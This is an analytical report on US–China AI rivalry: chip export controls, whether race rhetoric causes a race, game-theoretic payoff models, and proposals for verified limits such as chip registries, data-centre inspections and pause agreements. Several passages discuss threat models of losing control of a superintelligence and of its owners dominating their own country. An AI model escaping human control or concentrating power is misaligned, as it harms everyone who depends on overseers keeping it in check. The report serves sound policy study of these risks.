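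Some of these countries are the kind of customer the Action Plan was supposed to win. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia announced a halt to Hopper shipments, including the H200, two days after the rule came out. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned the previous week, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Either Beijing's import limits or the new mood in Washington could explain it. Xi met Trump soon afterwards despite the new rule.

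China turned down much of what Washington offered, even when its own companies were eager to buy. This is evidence against the hope that sales would make China dependent, but it doesn't prove the hope was always mistaken. Beijing made these choices after three years of American controls and might have been less wary without them.

### What the record means for race rhetoric

Biden's officials cited the AI race to explain why China must not have advanced chips. According to Transformer, the Trump administration kept this framing but "repurposed" it to justify selling China the chips. Phenomenal World reports that when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware. By the end of that year, the president was offering China the H200, and his officials were still promising to win the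 race.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials commit the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while restricting who may use that technology from abroad.

Race rhetoric alone does not determine whether a government tightens or loosens its export controls. A Dutch minister who accepts that there is a race could conclude that ASML should stop selling to China, or that it should sell as much as possible before Chinese toolmakers catch up. The rhetoric therefore cannot be relied on to hold together a coalition that restricts sales to China.

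Supporters of denying chips to China reply that Sacks and Nvidia misused the race narrative by keeping the word "race" but dropping the forecast that explains why losing would be dangerous. Amodei made this kind of argument at Davos in January 2026. He said that spreading American technology abroad may have made sense for telecoms equipment, but that AI has far greater strategic consequences. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026) reports that he compared the chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

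This reply is mostly right. The claim about coalitions is about governments that fear a rival's AI, and Krishnan, who dismissed talk of imminent AGI, did not share that fear. An administration with advisers like him could talk constantly about the race and still sell chips, so its behavior is weak evidence of what frightened governments would do.

But if the reply treats every loosening of export controls as misuse, no decision could count against the claim. Its supporters therefore need evidence of fear that is independent of the policy they use fear to explain. The November rule shows how hard that evidence is to get. Officials described the chips as "super intelligence" technology, even though the administration had played down AGI, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the export-control bureau. Officials may have become more afraid of China's AI.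 But they also expected close scrutiny from Congress over chips leaking to China, which could have produced the same rule without any change in their beliefs.

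## The case that race talk creates the race and blocks agreements

Critics of the race narrative think it helps to cause the race as well as getting in the way of agreements. If American leaders keep saying that China is racing to dominate the world through AI, Chinese leaders may decide that they had better race too, which would make the claim self-fulfilling.

Race talk could be self-fulfilling in some situations, but in others two rivals would race whatever anyone said. Critics often don't say which situation they mean, though a simple game shows the difference.

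### Where the argument comes from

The usual starting point is a short conference paper by two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), *An AI race for strategic advantage*. They considered the risks of both an actual race and talk of one, such as developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the talk "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's national goals for AI and companies' competition for scarce researchers.

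Ó hÉigeartaigh went much further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

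Race talk can create a race only if one is not already fully under way. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) gave some reasons to think the two countries were not yet racing. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many developers released their best models openly. They warned that a country that starts racing may provoke its rival into doing the same. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", meaning a self-fulfilling belief.

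These writers are less independent of one another than a list of their papers suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's history of how technology companies promoted the race story, and Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and a third writer wrote the 2026 paper that quotes him.

### Lower trust, a bigger prize and less political room

Race talk could cause harm in three independent ways, though critics tend to describe them as a single process.

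Race talk could lower trust. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives a Chinese version of this argument in *Beyond the AI Race*, arguing that treating one side's gain as the other's loss makes the security dilemma worse. Xiao adds a danger particular to AI: a system may malfunction in a way that looks like an attack. Because these systems act so fast, a government that already expects the worst has little time to find out what happened.

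Claiming in a Washington speech that China is racing to develop AI can lower trust on both sides. It can lead Americans to expect China to race and Chinese officials to expect the same of the United States.

Race talk could also make winning seem more valuable. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is a claim about how much victory is worth, not about what China intends. A government that believed this might race even against a rival it trusted.

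Critics answer that winning an AI race would be less valuable than it looks. Arbel and Tokson argue that the winner of a military AI race could keep its advantage only by using it to conquer the loser, wreck the loser's ability to do AI research or threaten the loser with annihilation. They doubt that politicians who promise to win have thought this through. They also think that a leader often helps its followers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

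Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that dominance depends on the size of the lead. AI at some future level 30 might give its owner complete dominance over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. A state that wants to dominate would therefore have to get far ahead and stay there, despite spies and possible sabotage.

These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't settle the question. Arbel and Tokson concede that the makers of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking tools have kept their leads for decades. They also accept that self-improving AI might give its owner a lasting lead, although they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this.

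Finally, race talk could make limits politically harder to propose. Xiao observes that officials struggle to suggest cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the related belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. He argues that this belief holds back regulation at home and reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

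Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, mostly writes about domestic rules, and he examines whether deregulation makes a country safer, leaving aside whether the race is real. His argument still applies to agreements between rivals, because a government that refuses to restrict its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation about restricting everyone's. The president could refuse even while privately trusting Beijing and seeing little value in winning the race, if opponents at home were ready to call any limit a surrender.

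### A game in which talk can cause a race

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 3, because it gains an advantage but may lose control of what it builds, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The payoffs measure only how much each state likes each outcome.

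This is an assurance game. Each side prefers mutual restraint to racing, but will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back.

- Holding back is worth 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is 4p.
- Racing is worth 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p), which is 2 + p.

Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be greater than two thirds.

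A state might start out 75 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75, so it holds back. Then a year of speeches about the race lowers its confidence to 60 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so it races. Its rival sees this, loses confidence and races too. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, although nothing about the technology has changed.

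Suppose that, in the same game, a leader who holds back loses half a point to political attacks at home, whatever the rival does. Holding back is then worth 4p − 0.5, and it is the better choice only if p exceeds five sixths. If the leader loses a full point, holding back is never the better choice, even if the leader is certain that the rival will hold back too.

### A prize too big for trust

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, with no political cost, holding back is still worth 4p. Racing is worth 5 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Holding back is better only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot be greater than 1. Even a state that is sure its rival will hold back does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

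This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The two states would race even if neither said anything about it, so reassuring speeches would not help and alarming ones would do no further harm.

So race talk is self-fulfilling only under fairly specific conditions. The states must be in an assurance game, they must trust each other enough to hold back before the talk begins, and the talk must push that trust below the threshold. In the example above, a state that was only 40 percent confident that its rival would hold back would have raced even without the talk.

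Critics can reply that race talk produced the 5. If leaders value victory at 5 only because people keep telling them that the winner takes everything, and its real value is 3, then race talk has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is a fair reply, but it requires critics to do more than show that the talk breeds mistrust. They also have to be right about how much a lead in AI is worth, and then convince governments of it.

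Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate in some ways. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Even a state that means to win has a reason to share methods for keeping such systems under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The claim that race talk blocks agreement is therefore weaker for exchanges about safety than for limits on development.

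### What imperfect checks can do

Verification can make trust useful again. Suppose the prize for racing alone is still 5, but the two states have agreed to hold back and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a breach. If they catch it, the other state also starts racing, and both get 2.

A state that races while its rival holds back now gets 5 half the time and 2 the other half, or 3.5 on average. The state that keeps its word gets 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average.

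- Holding back is worth 4 × p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + 3p.
- Racing is worth 3.5 × p + 2 × (1 − p), which is 2 + 1.5p.

Holding back is better when 1.5p is greater than 1, which brings back the threshold of two thirds.

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| One holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
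| Both race | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| Holding back pays if p is above | two thirds | no possible value | two thirds |

The checks have to be reasonably good, though not perfect. If inspectors catch a third of breaches or fewer, no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice. If they catch 80 percent, holding back is the better choice once a state is about 22 percent confident that its rival will do the same. Both figures assume that a state that keeps its word learns of a breach early enough to catch up.

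Once the states can check each other's compliance, restraint depends on trust, so race talk becomes dangerous again. Speeches that made no difference in the plain prisoner's dilemma could now break a verified agreement, or prevent one by persuading each side that the other will cheat.

Threats could also reduce the reward for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a scheme in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They are unsure whether to recommend it, because it might slow everyone down but could also lead to missile strikes on data centres.

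### Are the United States and China in an assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence are in a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They accept the beliefs of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then argue that these beliefs are strong reasons not to race.

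If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before its rival finished. The United States could avoid this danger only in three cases, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to have time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, since China could keep up if it stole the research and might attack if it couldn't.

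Racing would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match slow progress, and a sudden jump leaves very little time to develop ways to control the system. Even if control worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which could end American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would much prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to.

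Their illustrative payoffs make restraint look easy. Read in the way that fits their argument, their table gives mutual restraint a payoff of 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. Since a breach would be visible and would start a race that both sides dread, neither would have much reason to cheat.

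The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the low payoff they assign to racing alone. That payoff makes sense for a government that accepts the dangers they describe. A government that believed in the decisive advantage but thought its engineers could keep control would put the payoff much higher, perhaps above that of mutual restraint, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman show that advocates of racing ought to fear it, but which game governments are playing depends on what their leaders actually believe.

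Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in steps. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone 4. They lower the value of mutual racing because of the catastrophic risks, and then lower racing alone to 3 because the winner may not dominate after all. Racing is still never the worse choice at that point. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise mutual restraint to 5, mainly because they think cooperation would reduce the risks. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that is more than one third confident its rival will also hold back. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs more than the exact numbers, but the order depends on that last step. It assumes the two states can cooperate usefully, which is part of what the other side disputes.

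In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) vary the payoffs in a game where two states choose between pausing and racing. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. The result depends largely on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formula implies that a mutual pause can hold only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the figure drops to about 0.8. Compared with a government that expects this smaller advantage, one that hears the winner will take everything needs to fear losing control about twice as much before it will agree to pause.

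The model also complicates the case for getting ahead first. A front-runner with a big enough lead may choose to pause, as Anthropic and Amodei hope, but the state behind may see the pause as its chance and race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". They also expect the temptation to cut corners to be greatest when the two states are almost level. This is a problem for critics who say that leads in AI soon disappear, because fast copying makes winning less valuable but also keeps the rivals close together.

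Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, admit that the room for a pause "currently appears limited". They expect it to grow because experts, governments and the public have become more worried about losing control of AI.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI. Katzke and Futerman also don't expect arms control to work for AI in general, but they are more hopeful about a narrow ban on superintelligence projects, because they think such projects would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work. The projects could become harder to distinguish if developers learn to build superintelligence with far less compute.

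### The rivalry came first

Realists in international relations would say that the critics have cause and effect backwards. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each has to prepare for what a rival could do. The United States and China were already competing for military and economic power, AI adds to both, and people call this a race because they see one under way. Graham Allison, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, puts AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a reference to Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) also describes a superpower AI race as already under way. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, finds that most countries are competing to manage their dependence on others, but that the contest between the United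 States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post".

Realists can also point out that Chinese planners can tell what Washington is doing by counting data centres and reading the export rules, whatever American officials say in speeches. If those officials had justified the 2022 controls in neutral language, China would still have lost access to the chips.

Governments probably learn much more from each other's budgets and regulations than from the word "race", so changing the word while keeping the policies would not reassure Beijing much. This is a strong objection to the claim that race talk lowers trust. It is a weaker objection to the claims that race talk inflates the value of winning and leaves politicians less room to compromise, because the main audience for that talk is domestic. The politicians who set the budgets and regulations that Beijing studies had to decide how much winning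 was worth.

Critics can also accept that the rivalry came before the race talk but deny that it had to become a race. Katzke and Futerman distinguish wanting a general technological lead over China, which they call the dominant view in American politics, from racing to build superintelligence. Xiao proposes small joint projects on safety testing, shared terminology and ways to communicate about AI accidents, without asking either country to stop competing. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, which is hard to explain if rivalry alone forces states to race.

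An example from *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much a realist government's choice can depend on what it believes about its rival. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because building is the smaller risk. If it put the chance of China building one at 5 percent, it would hold back, so a false story about China's plans could be enough to change the decision.

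The critics' case is weakest if China has already decided to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They call such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. A realist who thinks Beijing would race whatever Washington says or does has no reason to accept that restraint has this effect.

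## The case that chip controls and verified limits can support each other

A government that expects its rival to race whatever happens will not hold back on trust, but it might if it could count the rival's chips and check how they were being used. Several groups have built proposals on this idea. They argue that governments can both control chips and agree on limits, because control over chips is what makes the limits enforceable.

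The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do.

### What three proposals would limit

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year story of what its forecasters think should happen. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit, as a contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI keeps improving, but under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI is roughly at the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

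Developers must also publish their methods so that each country can see what the other is working on. If the agreement collapses, both countries are meant to lose the data centres they built under it. In the scheme, as quoted in an unofficial *Executive summary*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. Each owner would destroy its machines before the rival could seize them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions another option, a kill switch that the rival holds.

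In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose stopping sooner and for longer, possibly for decades. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is lower than the amount used to train some existing models.

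The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips' worth of computing power outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at full speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Better algorithms would undermine these thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years a training run could reach the same level with one twenty-seventh of the computation. They therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and to enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. They admit that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead and sensitive information might leak.

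In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another without needing a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and some transparency about what happens inside them.

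| | Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Sabotage threats (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | How capable AI may become | The size of training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Any state's attempt to dominate through AI |
| **Role of chip supply** | Joint US–Chinese control of new chips, with nearly all chips in audited data centres | Monitoring of all but small clusters, and export controls on countries that stay out | Tracking chips to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states |
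| **Answer to a breach** | Destruction of data centres built under the deal | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Sabotage |

Today's export controls are aimed at China, but these proposals mostly aim them at other countries. In the MIRI draft, China and the United States run the agreement together and deny chips to countries that refuse to join. The proposals therefore show that an agreement could reuse the licences, the supply-chain records and the cooperation of allies, but not that Washington could sign limits with Beijing and go on withholding chips from it as before. Allies would need a new reason to cooperate, because fear of China could hardly justify controls that China was helping to run.

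In Plan A, the American advantage in chips does matter before the signing. Its authors think China would agree because it is behind and the American lead in compute would otherwise keep widening the gap in AI, so an enforced tie would be a good result for Beijing. But they don't treat export controls as essential in the meantime. The policy wishlist that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published with their interview of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, includes "enforcing or repealing export controls".

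### Finding and counting the chips

Verification starts with a registry of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement has to specify which types of chip it covers and how much compute someone would need to break the rules. The agreement can leave out ordinary electronics. One H100 costs about $40,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out, so phones don't contain them.

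New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them, and inspectors could record each one as it leaves. Existing chips are harder to register, but Plan A estimates that 98.5 percent of them could be located. Most sit in data centres that are too big and use too much electricity to hide, and sales records should lead to the rest.

That estimate looks optimistic for China. By Epoch AI's estimate, much of China's compute may be smuggled, and sales records are of little use once a smuggler has the chip. Inspectors would have to rely on electricity use, informants and China's own declarations. Export controls make a future agreement somewhat harder to verify, because they created the illegal trade and encouraged China to make chips that American officials cannot count without Chinese help.

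Checking that a registered chip has stayed put is easier. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 750 kilometres away. They think officials could start using this method within about a year, with security features that chips already have. The method is of little use for locating a chip still in a crate or a warehouse.

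Inspectors can also visit data centres. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could start immediately by counting the chips in each one and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which include destroying sample chips to test them and watching constantly for deception, are not yet feasible.

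A criminal case from 2026 shows why inspectors might need the more demanding audits. American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved filling a site with dummy servers that carried the labels and serial numbers of machines already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A government could put far more effort into deceiving inspectors.

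### Checking what the chips compute

Even a complete registry would not show whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model requires much less data exchange. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, which would slow training far more than it would slow the running of finished models.

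Inspectors could also check how chips were used by repeating some of the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices that record the data passing between machines. The data centre's owner declares what its chips were doing, and a computer trusted by the inspecting country reruns part of that work. If the results don't match the recorded data, the chips may have been doing something else. Engineers could in principle build this system from parts already on the market and fit it to existing data centres, and confidential data would never leave the building. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had added connections that bypass the devices.

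People disagree about how close this is to working. The Plan A contributor thinks the technology would take one to two years, presumably counted from when the work is funded. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the cost of a new data centre would rise by 0.1 to 1 percent. But *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

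Computer faults could be as dangerous to an agreement as cheating, because they can look like attempts to hide something. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting country treated every fault as a deliberate violation. The two countries would have to agree in advance on how to investigate suspicious results and test the system long enough to learn which faults are common.

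Checks on known chips cannot reveal what happens on unknown ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that large clusters would very likely be monitored, but that a cheating government might develop better algorithms in small secret data centres and train models there. Plan A calculates that the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to produce a runaway improvement in AI. That estimate depends on research being slowed as well as chips being counted. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a hidden cluster would be nine times as effective after two years.

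Some limits would be hard to check by any of these methods. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Trump and Xi would run into this problem if they tried to turn their understanding on military decisions into a verified limit.

### What anti-smuggling tools could do for an agreement

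Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods for the US export-control bureau, but they think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. A test that shows whether a chip has left Malaysia for China can also show whether it has left a declared data centre. Checks on a buyer's hidden owners could stop a government from collecting chips through front companies.

The same is true of audits of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The American rule of November 2026 depends on how much compute an overseas data centre provides to Chinese companies. Auditors who could measure this could also tell whether any customer had rented enough for a forbidden training run.

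So governments could start this work before they trust each other, and American officials already have a reason to do it. Harack argues that early investment would also lower the costs and ease the security worries hindering a later agreement. For now, the bureau lacks capacity because its budget is small and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would be enough, and they recommend leaving much of the work to exporters and independent auditors.

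But under export controls, American officials check what foreign customers do with American chips, and nobody checks the United States. An agreement would bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres, perhaps including those that serve the military. Better anti-smuggling tools would make these inspections more productive but no easier to accept.

### How long a pause could last

Inspections are useful only if they reveal a breach early enough for the other side to respond. The response window is the time a state has to act between a rival's secret breach of an agreement and the point when that breach becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this window shrinks while two countries jointly pause AI development. Gan, an economist, chose many of the inputs as illustrations and took others from the AI Futures Project's scenarios, so the results show how a mechanism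 works and are not forecasts of when a real agreement would fail.

The follower in the model starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from copying the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader pauses and the follower carries on, the follower soon has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

A simplified version of the model gives a formula for the catch-up time. In it, a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month.

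- Catch-up time is ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a.

Here u is the speed of copying relative to that of the follower's own research. When copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is about 3.9 and catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. If the follower copied nothing, catching up would take no longer than the lead.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months in the model, which doubles a country's research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 therefore has more chips than one that cheats from the outset, and it catches up in 8.61 months. One that starts at month 24 takes only 5.74 months. Neither country's AI improves before the cheating starts, so a government that watched only the gap in capabilities would not see that the follower could now catch up faster.

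Gan works out when inspections are worthwhile. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with inspections, much like the earlier one, except that inspectors must find the breach within the response window. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1 if inspectors catch it in time and the other country starts racing again. The chance of catching it in time is q.

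- Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5.
- Cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, which is 3.2 − 2.2q.

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once q, the chance that inspectors detect it within the window, reaches about 32 percent. A shorter window makes that level harder to reach because inspectors have less time. The required intensity of monitoring, m, is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a country was cheating. It equals 0.383 divided by the window in months, which gives 0.032 for a 12-month window and 0.067 for a 5.74-month window.

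Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. This limits m to about 0.056, which is enough to deter cheating only while the window lasts at least 6.89 months. The window drops below that length at month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

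| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding a breach | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research under the agreement | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

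The dates depend heavily on inputs that have little evidence behind them. Gan says that nothing guides the values placed on survival and control in the payoffs. The game also uses much lower chances of catastrophe than the AI scenario behind the rest of the model. With the scenario's own risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because early in the pause the leader would be too afraid of a race to restart one.

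A frightened government might also want more than Gan's standard of deterrence. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating brings no net gain on average, but it still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Suppose a government insisted on cutting the chance of success to 10 percent because it believed a successful breach would mean permanent domination. With a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. In this model, fear of a decisive advantage can rule out a verified pause even when both sides would benefit from one.

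### What a gap in compute does

A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. It relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive at Gan's baseline cost. An agreement could begin if that cost were halved, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

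In this model, a gap in compute helps an agreement last because it gives the leader more time to respond to a breach. This is the best argument that withholding chips can support verified limits, and it doesn't depend on the leader using that time to pull further ahead. But any one measure has only a modest effect. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware controls, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months, so guarding research secrets would help more.

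Plan A does the opposite: it makes developers publish their methods and lets other countries catch up with the frontier. There are good safety reasons for this, but it moves the two countries towards the case where Gan's agreements are hardest to sustain. Plan A also calls for a five-year pause. It would need cheap monitoring and a fast response from the beginning.

Limiting the supply of chips would address the problem more directly, because the window shrinks only as compute grows. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one supporter preferred a version of the plan that heavily restricts new compute instead of building many more data centres. Kokotajlo would respond to growing compute by making sure both countries lose the new machines if the agreement fails.

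A compute gap could also make the follower less willing to cooperate. Gan assumes that the two countries would share control equally if they raced. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat, and the last workable month would fall from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fall to 2.9. A leader with far more chips would probably expect more than half, so withholding chips might lengthen the response window but shorten the agreement. Gan does not link the two effects, and the model cannot show which would be larger.

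The model also leaves out what happens before the signing. Its follower accepts any agreement that is worth more than a race, regardless of how the leader has treated it. After years of export controls, Beijing might refuse terms that look favourable on paper. It might also respond by building its own chips faster, but Gan fixes the growth of compute in advance.

Gan counts only resources in the cost of monitoring, and acknowledges that this leaves out the argument of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that inspections can endanger a state by revealing too much. If inspectors in a data centre also learned how to attack it, a government could refuse inspections however few resources they required.

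### Whether anyone would stay in

The central objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that monitoring can detect broken rules but cannot make a country want to keep them. The paper argues that Plan A treats a shared danger as if it were a bargain both sides could accept. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment, and better inspections would not resolve this conflict.

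Plan A predicts that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand how powerful AI could become. The essay replies that those leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. It also objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain for their own interests, and that placing data centres where a rival can seize them encourages a rush to attack or destroy them during a false alarm.

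In the essay, individual authors give their plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

The objection is convincing against any plan that expects good monitoring to produce an agreement by itself, but less convincing as a reason to neglect monitoring. A government might leave an agreement because it suspects its rival is already cheating, and inspections can remove that suspicion. But inspections cannot settle who should be ahead, and a government that was falling behind could leave even if its rival had kept every promise.

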